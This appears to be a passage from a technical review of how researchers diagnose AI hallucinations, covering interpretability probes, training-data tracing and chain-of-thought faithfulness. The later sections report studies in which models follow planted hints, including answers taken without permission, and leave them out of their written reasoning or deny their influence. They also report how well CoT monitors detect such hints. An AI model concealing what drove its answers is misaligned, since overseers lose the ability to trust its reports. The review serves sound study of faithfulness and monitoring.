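The most accurate probe, which uses the difference between activations with and without the image, is the least informative about the cause. Its labels come from comparing the model's behaviour under the same two conditions. A non-mirage-like label means the model declined or hesitated without the image, so the probe can score well by detecting activity that leads to declining. Some of its 96 per cent accuracy is therefore expected, whatever the model does with an image. The probe is also of little practical use as a detector, because it requires a run without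 the image, and the investigator can read the response from that run instead.

### Measuring how much the question gives away

The argument for two kinds of mirage depends mostly on differences between benchmarks. Probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose radiology questions give little context. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that VQA-RAD produces mainly spurious images, while the other benchmarks produce a mixture that is harder for one probe to detect. They support this with a measure called the Prior Harnessing Index (PHI):

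PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | empty prompt)

The "empty" prompt is actually "What is the answer?" PHI is positive when the text of the question makes the correct answer more likely. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3, PHI is ln 3, or about 1.10. The researchers measured it only for Ovis:

| Benchmark | Average PHI | Correlation between PHI and mirage-like labels |
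|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| MMMU-Pro | 1.20 | −0.23 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.30 | 0.14 |

With natural logarithms, an average of 1.20 means the question typically makes the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely, while −0.41 means it cuts the probability by about a third. The researchers infer that on VQA-RAD, where the text doesn't help, the model must be drawing on a false image.

A low PHI doesn't rule out that the text of the question produced the model's answer, because PHI covers only the correct answer. For example, asking what type of fracture is visible can strongly favour "hairline fracture" even when the bone is healthy. PHI would then be low even though the text had produced the answer. An investigator with access to token probabilities could make the measure more useful by calculating it for the model's actual answer instead of the correct one.

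The format of the questions may also affect PHI. MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA are multiple-choice, but the prompt "What is the answer?" offers no options. Suppose a model gives the letter B a probability of 0.02 after that prompt and 0.25 after a question with four options. PHI would be about 2.5 even if the question contained no clues to the answer.

The researchers also had GPT-5-mini judge which questions a person would need the image to answer. It judged the image necessary for 98 per cent of the mirage-like cases on VQA-RAD, compared with 58 per cent on MMMU-Pro and 50 per cent on MedXpertQA. But it judged the same of 99 per cent of the non-mirage-like cases on VQA-RAD, so the high figure reflects the benchmark and is little evidence about its mirages. Separating two mixed mechanisms should have improved the probes' accuracy, but training them separately on questions that did and didn't need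 the image didn't. The researchers say people and models may need images for different questions.

Ben-Levi and colleagues call the split a hypothesis that needs causal tests. One test would be to find activations that represent a fracture when the model receives an X-ray of one, and suppress them when the X-ray is missing. If the model then reported far fewer fractures but could still answer written questions about them, a spurious image would be the better explanation.

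Ahmed and colleagues' account covers both proposed kinds of mirage. They suppose that a model without an image averages over the images its training data make likely for the question, in effect answering about the likeliest one. This could explain why mirages so often report disease, since people tend to collect images that show something noteworthy. However, the account describes only the probabilities of the answers, which could be the same whether a model forms an internal image or goes directly from words to an answer. Ahmed and colleagues also reduced mirages with their training method without first sorting them into kinds.

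### Internal features for familiar names

Researchers have stronger causal evidence about how language models respond to unfamiliar names. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few features from a large set. These features are patterns of internal activity, unlike the input features that serve as cues, and many correspond to a recognisable concept.

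They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each internal feature, they calculated:

separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. To avoid features that work only for, say, films, they chose the ones whose lowest score across the four subjects was highest. One feature was active for LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", and another was active for the unknown player Wilson Brown and the invented song "Turquoise Submarine".

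The evidence so far is only correlational, and the features might track how common a name is. So the researchers steered the chat version of the smaller model with these features on 100 questions about unknown names, using ten random features as a control. Adding the unknown-name feature made the model decline to answer almost every time, while adding the known-name feature slightly reduced how often it declined. They also altered the weights so that no component could write to the unknown-name feature, and the model declined much less often.

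Further experiments suggest that the unknown-name feature affects the retrieval of facts as well as the model's tendency to decline to answer. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens, and activation patching showed that some of them carry facts from the name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These heads attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature made them attend less to known names too.

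These results call for some caution because the researchers' interventions were large, about twice the normal size of the activations, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Still, the results show that a signal about the name can make a model decline to answer even when it has the fact, and that a model without the fact can answer because that signal is weak.

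### How false familiarity produces an invented answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied the same problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company released in October 2024. They built a replacement model with 30 million internal features, traced how features activated or suppressed one another, and then tested the suspected links by intervening in the original model.

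One prompt asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, and Claude replied that it couldn't find a record of him. The researchers compared this with the same question about Michael Jordan and proposed the following mechanism:

1. Any question in the usual chat format activates "can't answer" features, so declining is the default.
2. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen that default.
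3. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress both groups and allow the model to answer.

When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, Claude named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, Claude sometimes responded with words such as "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline to answer the Jordan prompt, and many interventions had to be very strong to have an effect. The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

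A model can invent an answer when a name is familiar but it doesn't know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. The "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. Without intervention, Claude declined to name a paper by the less well-known Josh Batson, but it invented one when the researchers activated the same features.

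The Karpathy error has two parts that an investigator should explain separately. Claude's familiarity with Karpathy's name explains why it answered at all. His association with deep learning probably explains why it chose a famous paper in that field, but the interventions tested only the first explanation.

The mechanism explains the answer about Anton Brelkov less well. Because his name is invented, the model should still tend to decline. Perhaps a familiar-looking surname can weaken that tendency, or the model that answered "Russia" never had a strong one. Even Claude guessed that Batkin played pickleball when given an unfinished sentence outside the chat format.

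There are also limits to how far the mechanism generalises. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are successful cases. Declining is not the default for every model. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), some models often declined when asked about unfamiliar people, while others always produced a confident biography.

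### Tests on newer models

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the components that determine whether a model answers or declines. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3. The questions included ones with no known answer and ones for which the necessary document was missing. Before the model produced any text, they calculated:

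Δ = highest logit for a token that starts an answer − highest logit for a token that starts an expression of doubt

A positive Δ means the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6 per cent of cases. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but it was still zero or above for 27 per cent of them. The researchers conclude that the models had indications that these questions were unanswerable and answered anyway.

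The average difference in Δ doesn't prove this, because the signs could be missing in exactly the cases where the models answered. A classifier trained on selected components provides better evidence, because it was 12.2 points more accurate than the sign of Δ at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. A similar classifier trained on randomly chosen components was no more accurate than Δ on average.

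To select the components, the researchers adjusted how much each one contributed and kept those that affected Δ, typically about 5 per cent of the total. Components that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that promote declining in later ones. Amplifying the two groups by up to three times had the expected effects:

| Intervention | Answers to unanswerable questions | Declines answerable questions |
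|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Amplify components that promote answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Amplify components that promote declining | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Surprisingly, when the researchers removed the components that promote answering, 31.7 per cent of cases switched from declining to answering, and only 3.4 per cent switched the other way. They explain that these components also help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A label such as "promotes answering" can therefore oversimplify what a component does.

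Their findings support the general idea that a model can have a signal to decline and still answer. They fit less well with the order of events in Claude, where declining is the default and familiarity suppresses it. In these ten models, the tendency to answer builds up first and the correction often comes too late. The studies also used different questions, with Nguyen and colleagues studying unanswerable questions and Lindsey and colleagues studying names. Neither account explains wrong answers to questions that the model could have answered correctly.

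For models that take images, results from one design may not apply to another. *Where Hallucinations Live* (2026) found a hallucination circuit in some models that convert images into codes from a fixed list, but not in several models that represent images as continuous numbers, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) examined conflicts between an image and a model's prior expectations in ten vision-language designs. Steering had to cover every token position because visual information was spread across the whole prompt. An investigator who steers only the last token position could wrongly conclude that the image has no effect.

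### Testing whether an answer depends on the name

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an internal test that separates cue-driven errors from errors with no clear cue. In one example, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with Chicago, a city that often appears with his name. In another, it gives Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom it has no information.

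They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 unfinished factual statements. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the name, so that later tokens could no longer draw information from it, and measured how much the probabilities of the possible next tokens changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, and M is their average. If the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning that it depended strongly on the name. They called the rest unassociated. About 16 per cent of Llama's errors were associated.

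The threshold is strict. Because it is an average, many correct answers must fall below it, even though the model presumably needed the name to give them. Some "unassociated" errors may therefore also depend a fair amount on the name.

Probes detected unassociated errors much better than associated ones. With Llama's activations at the last token, the AUROC was 0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.69 for associated ones. The answer's probability was no better than guessing on associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.49. Wang and colleagues saw a similar failure with strong surname cues. The labels explain part of the gap, since the researchers selected associated errors that depended on the name about as much as correct answers did. But associated errors again behaved like correct answers when the researchers altered the activations at the name and at the last token, which they hadn't used for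 the labels.

One of their findings is useful even without access to the model's weights. Among the people and things with the most Wikipedia views, 14 per cent of Llama's answers were associated errors and 34 per cent were unassociated errors. Among those with the fewest views, the figures were 1 and 94 per cent. A wrong answer about a famous person is therefore more likely to come from a strong association than a wrong answer about an obscure one, although unassociated errors are more common in both groups.

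An associated error isn't necessarily cue-driven. Blocking the name cuts off everything the model has learned about that person, including any false statement it memorised. A model that had learned "Obama was born in Chicago" from faulty text would depend on the name just as much as one misled by a loose association. For the Brelkov error, a researcher could block attention to the surname and, separately, to the first name. If blocking the surname lowered the probability of "Russia" much more, that would point to the surname as the cue, as editing the prompt does, but without changing the prompt's words.

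## Tracing the error to the training data

If blocking attention to the surname "Brelkov" makes "Russia" much less likely, the model relied on the surname, but we don't know how it came to associate the two. A cue is spurious in the strict sense only if it is correlated with the answer in the training data, and neither outputs nor activations can establish that. The answer might instead come from an instruction in the prompt, as the invented file name did in Karvonen and colleagues' test. To remove a correlation, developers also need to know which data contain it.

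### Finding the words that reproduce an error

Sun and colleagues attribute hallucinations to misleading associations between words. They also offer a method for finding the words in a prompt that led to an error and looking them up in the training text. The method uses their measure of association, Ψ. If "Elton John" appears in 2 per cent of all answers but in 20 per cent of answers to prompts containing "Lion King", Ψ is ln 10, or about 2.3.

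Nobody can calculate this over every possible prompt, so the method works with variants of the prompt that went wrong:

1. Replace random tokens with similar ones, such as "Raymond" with "Robert" or "born" with "died". Sun and colleagues made 512 variants.
2. Run the model on the variants and record which answers contain the error.
3. Calculate Ψ for each token of the original prompt and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens.
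4. Extend each of these by one more token from the prompt, in every possible way, and keep the best 20 fragments. Repeat until the fragments are long enough or the scores stop improving.

Keeping 20 candidates helps find tokens that matter only in combination, but the estimates become less reliable as fragments grow. If each variant replaces half the tokens, a five-token fragment stays intact in only about 16 of the 512 variants.

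To check the fragments, Sun and colleagues placed them in new prompts, surrounded by random tokens or by text from other language models. The errors came from the benchmark introduced in *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025). With fragments half as long as the original prompt, the same error reappeared 46.5 per cent of the time for Llama-70B and 42.5 per cent for Olmo-7B. The best of the standard methods, which score each token's importance within a single prompt, reached 19.8 and 27.5 per cent. The comparison favours the new method, because only the new method selects fragments for reproducing the error across prompts.

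In one example, GPT-4o received a link to a paper on the preprint site arXiv and summarised a different one, "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization". A fragment of the prompt, made up mostly of pieces of the link, including the first digits of the paper's number, was enough to produce the error. GPT-4o still named the Adam paper when the rest of the prompt was gibberish or a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon. A cue edit would show whether the error disappears without the fragment.

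This part of the method needs only output access. For Olmo-7B, Sun and colleagues could go further, because its pretraining text, Dolma, is public. They searched about 400 million documents and calculated, for each fragment:

share = documents containing the fragment and the wrong answer / documents containing the fragment

Across the fragments, this share correlated at 0.72 with how often the fragment reproduced the error, so it accounts for about half of the variation (0.72² ≈ 0.52). Some of the relationship may reflect differences between subjects, since the figure pools several kinds of question. The matching is also loose, because the tokens can be far apart in a 4,096-token document. Still, the result links errors to correlations in the model's own training text, which tests on GPT-4o can't do.

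### Searching for exact text

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the wrong answer itself. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for the OLMo models. The tool finds the longest stretches of a response that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the rarest, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens, including text from later stages of training. Tracing an average response takes about 4.5 seconds on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of disk space.

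Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the documents' relevance from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. These ratings measure whether a document is on the same subject, not whether it influenced the response. The researchers warn against treating the documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it.

Exact search also misses reworded sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code snippets with renamed identifiers. The tool did well on seven-token snippets, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points below a competing method at ranking the true source. According to *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches, so it can highlight a passage that never occurs as a whole in the data. That paper's own tool, SimpleTrace,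 labels whether a document contains the full response or only part of it.

Among the other successors, *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) allows inexact matches in 1.4 trillion tokens, but its 21.6-terabyte index took about 54 hours to build. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searches only for exact text, with an index less than half the size of the corpus it searches.

*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that a count of exact matches is a minimum, because a different quotation mark or line break can prevent a match. A count of zero can also mean that the search service failed. Searching for a phrase known to be in the corpus will reveal such a failure and takes only about 30 milliseconds.

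Ravichander and colleagues use corpus searches to sort errors into three types. In type A, the training data contained the correct fact. In type B, it contained the false claim, or a true one that the model took out of context. In type C, it contained neither the correct fact nor such a claim. One error can be both A and B, since a corpus may include both news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and claims on conspiracy websites that he was born in Kenya.

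Their case studies show why it helps to read the matches. Many software packages that models seemed to have invented appeared in the corpora. Some were private modules in someone's project, functions inside another package, or parts of programs in another language. In these cases, the model used a real name in a setting where it didn't work. When models gave the wrong university for a US senator, the right one was often in the corpus, so missing data is a poor explanation. When models invented meetings between historical figures, the two names rarely appeared in the same document.

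Assigning an error to one of these types does not show whether the model relied on a cue. The surname guess would probably count as type C, because no document mentions Anton Brelkov, but a correlation in the data could still have produced it. Kalai and colleagues also showed that a model can make errors even when its training text contains no errors.

### Counting words that occur together

To test the surname explanation, an investigator needs to count how often "-kov" and "Russia" occur together. The raw count means little, because almost any two common words will share some documents. OLMo-2-32B-Instruct's training data contain about 3.2 billion documents. If two unrelated words each appear in 1 per cent of them, about 320,000 documents will contain both by chance. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), on which Sun and colleagues based Ψ, corrects for this:

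PMI = log [ P(both words) / (P(first word) × P(second word)) ]

It is zero when the words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. For the surname, it is most useful to compare how often a Russian birthplace appears in the text for people whose names end in "-kov" and for people with other surnames.

The investigator should also count how often the right answer, if there is one, occurs with the cue in the training data. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses the term "shortcut key" for an item that is more frequent in the pretraining data than the one the prompt supports. If the right answer occurs with the cue even more often than the wrong answer does, the wrong answer's association with the cue is less likely to explain the error.

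In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the people, places and things in every passage of English Wikipedia, then trained models on it. The number of passages that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer predicted the models' accuracy better than Wikipedia page views, mentions of the subject or mentions of the answer.

Their labels distinguish Buffalo the city from the football team, which ordinary text search can't do. As they retrieved more passages, over 97 per cent of the matches from labelled search were still correct, but the figure fell to 84 per cent for exact names and to 27 per cent for a search that ignored capitals and included alternative names. However, labelling 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight H100 graphics processors, so at that speed OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion would take more than 17 years. For a corpus of that size, the investigator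 will usually have to search by text and check a sample of matches by hand.

Similar counts also correlate with accuracy in models that take images. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) calculated PMI for pairs of words in LAION-400M, a public dataset of images and captions. For CLIP, a model that matches images to text, PMI had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy on artificial images. For larger multimodal models built on CLIP, the correlation was 0.62 on one set of questions and 0.70 on another. These results concern average accuracy, so they don't identify the cause of any one wrong answer.

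### Estimating the influence of training examples

Influence functions don't depend on shared words. They estimate how the model's output would change if developers removed one training example and trained the model again. For a training example z and an output q, the score is:

influence = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is lower when the model gives the text a higher probability. The gradient ∇L describes how the loss changes as each weight changes, and H describes how the gradient changes. Roughly, the score is high when learning from z would also make q more probable. Calculating H⁻¹ exactly is impractical for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

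Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked three approximations by retraining. They trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences relevant to particular facts or grammatical patterns. For the cases that a model got right only when trained with those sentences, they tested whether the influence scores identified the sentences.

One grammatical pattern appeared in up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-scoring sentences. For facts, at most 35 per cent of the top ten mentioned both the subject and the answer, and on Wikipedia at most 26 per cent did. With the most consistent approximation, 66 per cent of the top Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the two. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", partly because the scoring gave extra weight to short texts.

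The experiments used about 1,730 hours of graphics processor time, including failed runs, even though the largest training set had only 5.6 billion tokens and the researchers scored only a sample of about five million sentences. The researchers studied correct answers, so it is less certain how accurate influence scores are for errors. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that relying on one family of methods may give an incomplete picture.

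An investigator can make the scores more specific by subtracting each training example's influence on the right answer from its influence on the wrong one. Sindlinger and colleagues did the reverse for correct answers, and for some grammatical patterns they needed this contrast to find the relevant sentences.

### Why a matching passage may not be the cause

Retraining provides the most direct evidence of what a passage contributed. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated a short stretch of training from early versions of two OLMo 2 models, replacing every document in that stretch that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a target fact. Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always choosing the most common answer.

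Replacing documents that mentioned either the subject or the answer stopped the learning completely. This affected far more documents, 17 to 44 per cent compared with 0.5 to 4.7 per cent. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so general damage to the models is an unlikely explanation. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) controls for such damage in another way, by removing random sentences but keeping all those about the facts under study.

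These results make the influence scores look more credible. A sentence that mentions only Paris may have helped a model learn that Paris is the capital of France, even though a search for sentences with both names would miss it.

Sindlinger and colleagues' retraining also shows that a matching passage in the training text can mislead, because the model may not need it to answer correctly. Of the 3,221 facts whose subject and answer occurred together at least ten times, their Wikipedia model got about 660 right. A search of the original text would have found matching passages for all 660. But after the team removed the sentences containing both subject and answer, along with many that mentioned only one, the retrained model still got about 400 of the 660 right. The filter may have missed some alternative names, and the model may have guessed some answers from other patterns.

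The stage of training at which a model sees a cue also matters. Only 1.6 billion of the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo-2-32B-Instruct come from post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and answer questions. That is less than 0.04 per cent, but a cue in this text could have a disproportionate effect. The search agent that relied on a fake web-index label learned to do so in later training. Even during pretraining, Gottesman and colleagues' largest model learned the highest share of new facts in the final part.

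An investigator should therefore check which stages of training an index covers. The index in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* omits the last part of OLMo 2's pretraining. Sun and colleagues tested an instruction-trained model but searched only its pretraining text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) is a better example, with separate word counts for two stages of OLMo 2's training.

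### When the training data are closed

Most commercial developers don't release their training data, so outsiders have to search public text instead, as Wang and colleagues did with Wikipedia. *Infini-gram mini* lets anyone search several large collections, including web pages gathered between January and March 2025. Gottesman and colleagues offer some support for using public text as a substitute, since their Wikipedia counts were also the best predictor of accuracy for models trained on more than Wikipedia.

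However, the choice of corpus can change the result. Sindlinger and colleagues checked 7,731 facts from one benchmark and found 3,221 whose subject and answer occurred together at least ten times in Wikipedia. They found only 601 in a slightly larger sample of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. Failing to find a correlation in one public corpus is therefore weak evidence that it was missing from a commercial model's training data.

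A match doesn't prove that the model learned from that corpus either. Ravichander and colleagues looked for invented software packages in the text they thought each model might have used:

| Model | Corpus searched | Invented packages found |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Dolma, its known training data | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Llama-3-70B | C4, a possible source | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText, a possible source | 13 of 25 (52%) |

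The match rate was lowest for the only model whose training data was known. The samples are small and the models invented different names, so this doesn't mean that Dolma had less influence. Some names, such as "my_class" and "container", are also so common that they would turn up in almost any large collection of code.

Public text is most useful for checking broad correlations. If "-kov" goes with Russian birthplaces in several independent collections, a commercial model's training data probably contained the same pattern. That inference is much weaker for a rare phrase or a single document. Recent web pages may also postdate the model's training, and some may repeat its errors. Public corpora contain almost no information about private post-training data, so searching them would miss a cue the model learned there.

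## Asking the model for its reasons

Anyone who can prompt a model can ask it why it gave an answer, even if its weights and training data are not public. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought or reasoning trace. This text does not necessarily describe what caused the answer, but *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI treated it as a way of interpreting a model.

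Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the answer. They can check this only when they already know part of what caused the answer, so they introduce a cause themselves.

### The planted-hint experiment

The experiment adds a cue to a prompt, whereas most cue edits take one away:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that favours a different option.
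3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

disclosure rate = cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint / cases in which the answer changed to match it

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers to the example questions. These features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published in 2025 by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested models trained to reason at length. The prompts contained one of six types of hint, including an expert's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and an answer obtained through unauthorised access. When the models followed a hint,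 Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a longer explanation isn't necessarily more reliable.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. He scored the same cases in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, software accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases, such as "professor said", and passed the rest to three other models.

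| Hint | Cases in which the model followed it | Disclosed, according to Claude | Disclosed, according to the phrase search and three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You" chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The metadata give this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
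| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Overall, the rates were 69.7 and 82.6 per cent. The gap was widest for the hint that gave a professor's opinion, probably because the reasoning often mentioned the opinion without presenting it as the reason for the answer. The wording of the hints may matter too. DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8 per cent as scored by Claude, almost twice the figure from 2025, and Young notes that his hints were more explicit than Chen and colleagues'. A disclosure rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, hints and scoring method.

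In some cases, the model may also have been right not to mention the hint. Young ran each version of a question only once, so an answer could switch to the hinted option by chance. With a sixth hint, which only moved the target option to the top of the list, the answer switched to that option in 186 of 5,976 runs. If chance produced that many switches for every hint, it would account for more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row, but only about 6 per cent of those in the last.

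### What a mention or a silence is worth

Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a cue did or did not cause an error, and that a model never blames a cue wrongly. With d for the disclosure rate, the probability that the cue was responsible when the reasoning doesn't mention it is:

(1 − d) / (2 − d)

By Claude's scoring, the share of hints that Young's 12 models disclosed ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. If an investigator starts with a 50 per cent probability that the model relied on a cue, the model's silence about it would reduce that to 38 per cent for the first model and 9 per cent for the second. But the investigator rarely knows which disclosure rate applies. GPT-OSS-120B disclosed 84.9 per cent of hints overall but only 16.7 per cent of those about its own earlier answer, and at that lower rate silence reduces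 the probability only to 45 per cent. Planted hints are also conspicuous, so models may fail to mention cues such as the ending of a surname or the position of a line in a file far more often.

A mention of a cue is more useful. If the reasoning about Anton Brelkov includes "the surname sounds Russian", the investigator knows to edit the surname first. This is only a lead, because a cue can appear in the reasoning without having affected the answer, but a set of matched pairs can confirm it.

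The reasoning trace is a better place to look for a mention of the hint than the final answer, which often omits it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports a keyword search of 10,506 cases in which the same 12 models followed a hint. Keywords for the hint appeared only in the trace in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both the trace and the answer in 32.4 per cent, only in the answer in 0.5 per cent and in neither in 11.8 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B's answers contained none of the keywords in 819 cases. The search probably overstates how often the models acknowledged a hint in their traces, because the keywords included ordinary words such as "consistent" and "source", which can easily appear by chance in a text of several thousand tokens. Some providers show users only a summary of the trace, which can omit the mention.

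### Asking after the answer

When asked a follow-up question, a model generates new text, which may not describe how it reached its first answer. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested this on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with hints that always pointed to a wrong option. When the prompt only asked the models to think step by step, they mentioned the hint in 20.7 per cent of trials. This figure isn't comparable with Young's because it includes trials in which the hint didn't influence the model, so there was no influence to disclose.

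Mehta then asked whether the model had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced its reasoning. In 99.4 per cent of those trials, the model replied it had noticed one. Mehta concludes that the models deliberately left the hints out, but acknowledges that the question may have prompted the replies. A model that can reread the prompt can find a hint there even if the hint did not affect its answer.

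The replies about influence look much less reliable. Across the main experiment, models followed a hint without mentioning it in 382 trials. Mehta classes 65 of these as admitted afterwards and 317 as denied. Only about 33 replies denied noticing a hint, so most of the 317 presumably denied that it had any influence. If so, asking directly failed to reveal the cause in about five of six cases.

Telling a model in advance to look for hints causes other problems. When models were given that instruction, Mehta's software counted a reported hint in 68.2 per cent of 220 trials that contained none. The true rate of false reports may be much lower, because the software counted any response containing words such as "hint" or "notice", including denials such as "I notice no hints". In another test, the instruction lowered accuracy from 43.6 to 27.7 per cent and raised the rate at which models followed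 the hints from 29.5 to 53.2 per cent. The questions weren't matched between conditions, so the exact differences are uncertain. Even so, adding the instruction may change the behaviour under investigation.

### Reasoning that transmits a cue without naming it

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can omit a hint and still be part of what produced the answer. They tested this by moving reasoning between prompts. In these formulas, p is the probability of the hinted answer, and the plain reasoning comes from a run without the hint:

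direct effect = p(hint in prompt, plain reasoning) − p(no hint, plain reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, reasoning from the hinted run) − p(no hint, plain reasoning)

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.10 when it sees neither the hint nor the reasoning from a hinted run. Adding only the hint raises this to 0.25, and adding only the reasoning raises it to 0.60. The direct effect is 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.50, so the hint works mainly through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint.

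With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero in all three small models tested, on all three sets of questions. Some of the reasoning classed as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it, since the model used to detect mentions found only 31 per cent of them. Still, the result fits a common experience with wrong answers, where the steps look like an independent argument and do lead to the answer, but something else determined which answer they would reach.

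Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned the hint was close to 90 per cent for one Gemma model and below 50 per cent for two Llama models. With hints in metadata, extra samples made little difference. They take the increase with more samples as evidence that the samples omitting the hint were merely incomplete. However, the chance of at least one mention can't fall as samples are added, and a mention in 13 per cent of runs is enough to reach about 90 per cent over 16. Even if their interpretation is wrong, an investigator can still run the failing prompt 16 times, read every trace and test any cues mentioned.

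### Tasks that need written steps

Written reasoning is more informative when the model can't do the task without it. One hint in Dhoot and Hao's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026) numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the correct option as (X + D) mod 4, the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so X + D is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 and points to C. If a model has to write out this calculation to use the hint, its written reasoning shows that it used the hint.

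The research organisation METR tested the idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 maths questions that they had failed ten times out of ten, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer and others took several steps to work out. METR examined 21,272 reasoning traces in which the model couldn't have used the clue without writing out its reasoning. Only three plausibly left out both the clue and the steps for working it out. Traces often left out clues that needed no working out.

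These results come from favourable conditions. The models ignored many of the clues until METR wrote a prompt to get them to use the clues, and that prompt may also have made the models mention them more often. METR tried to counter this with other prompts that encouraged the models to obscure their reasoning, and its conclusions held.

METR also had another model, o3, read the traces without seeing the clues and decide whether the first model had used one. It detected 99.3 per cent of the cases and raised a false alarm in 3.8 per cent of the traces written without a clue. It did almost as well on clues that needed no work, probably in part because a correct answer to a hard maths problem looks suspicious when the working is missing. Missing working wouldn't help detect a clue about a birthplace, because recalling a birthplace needs no working.

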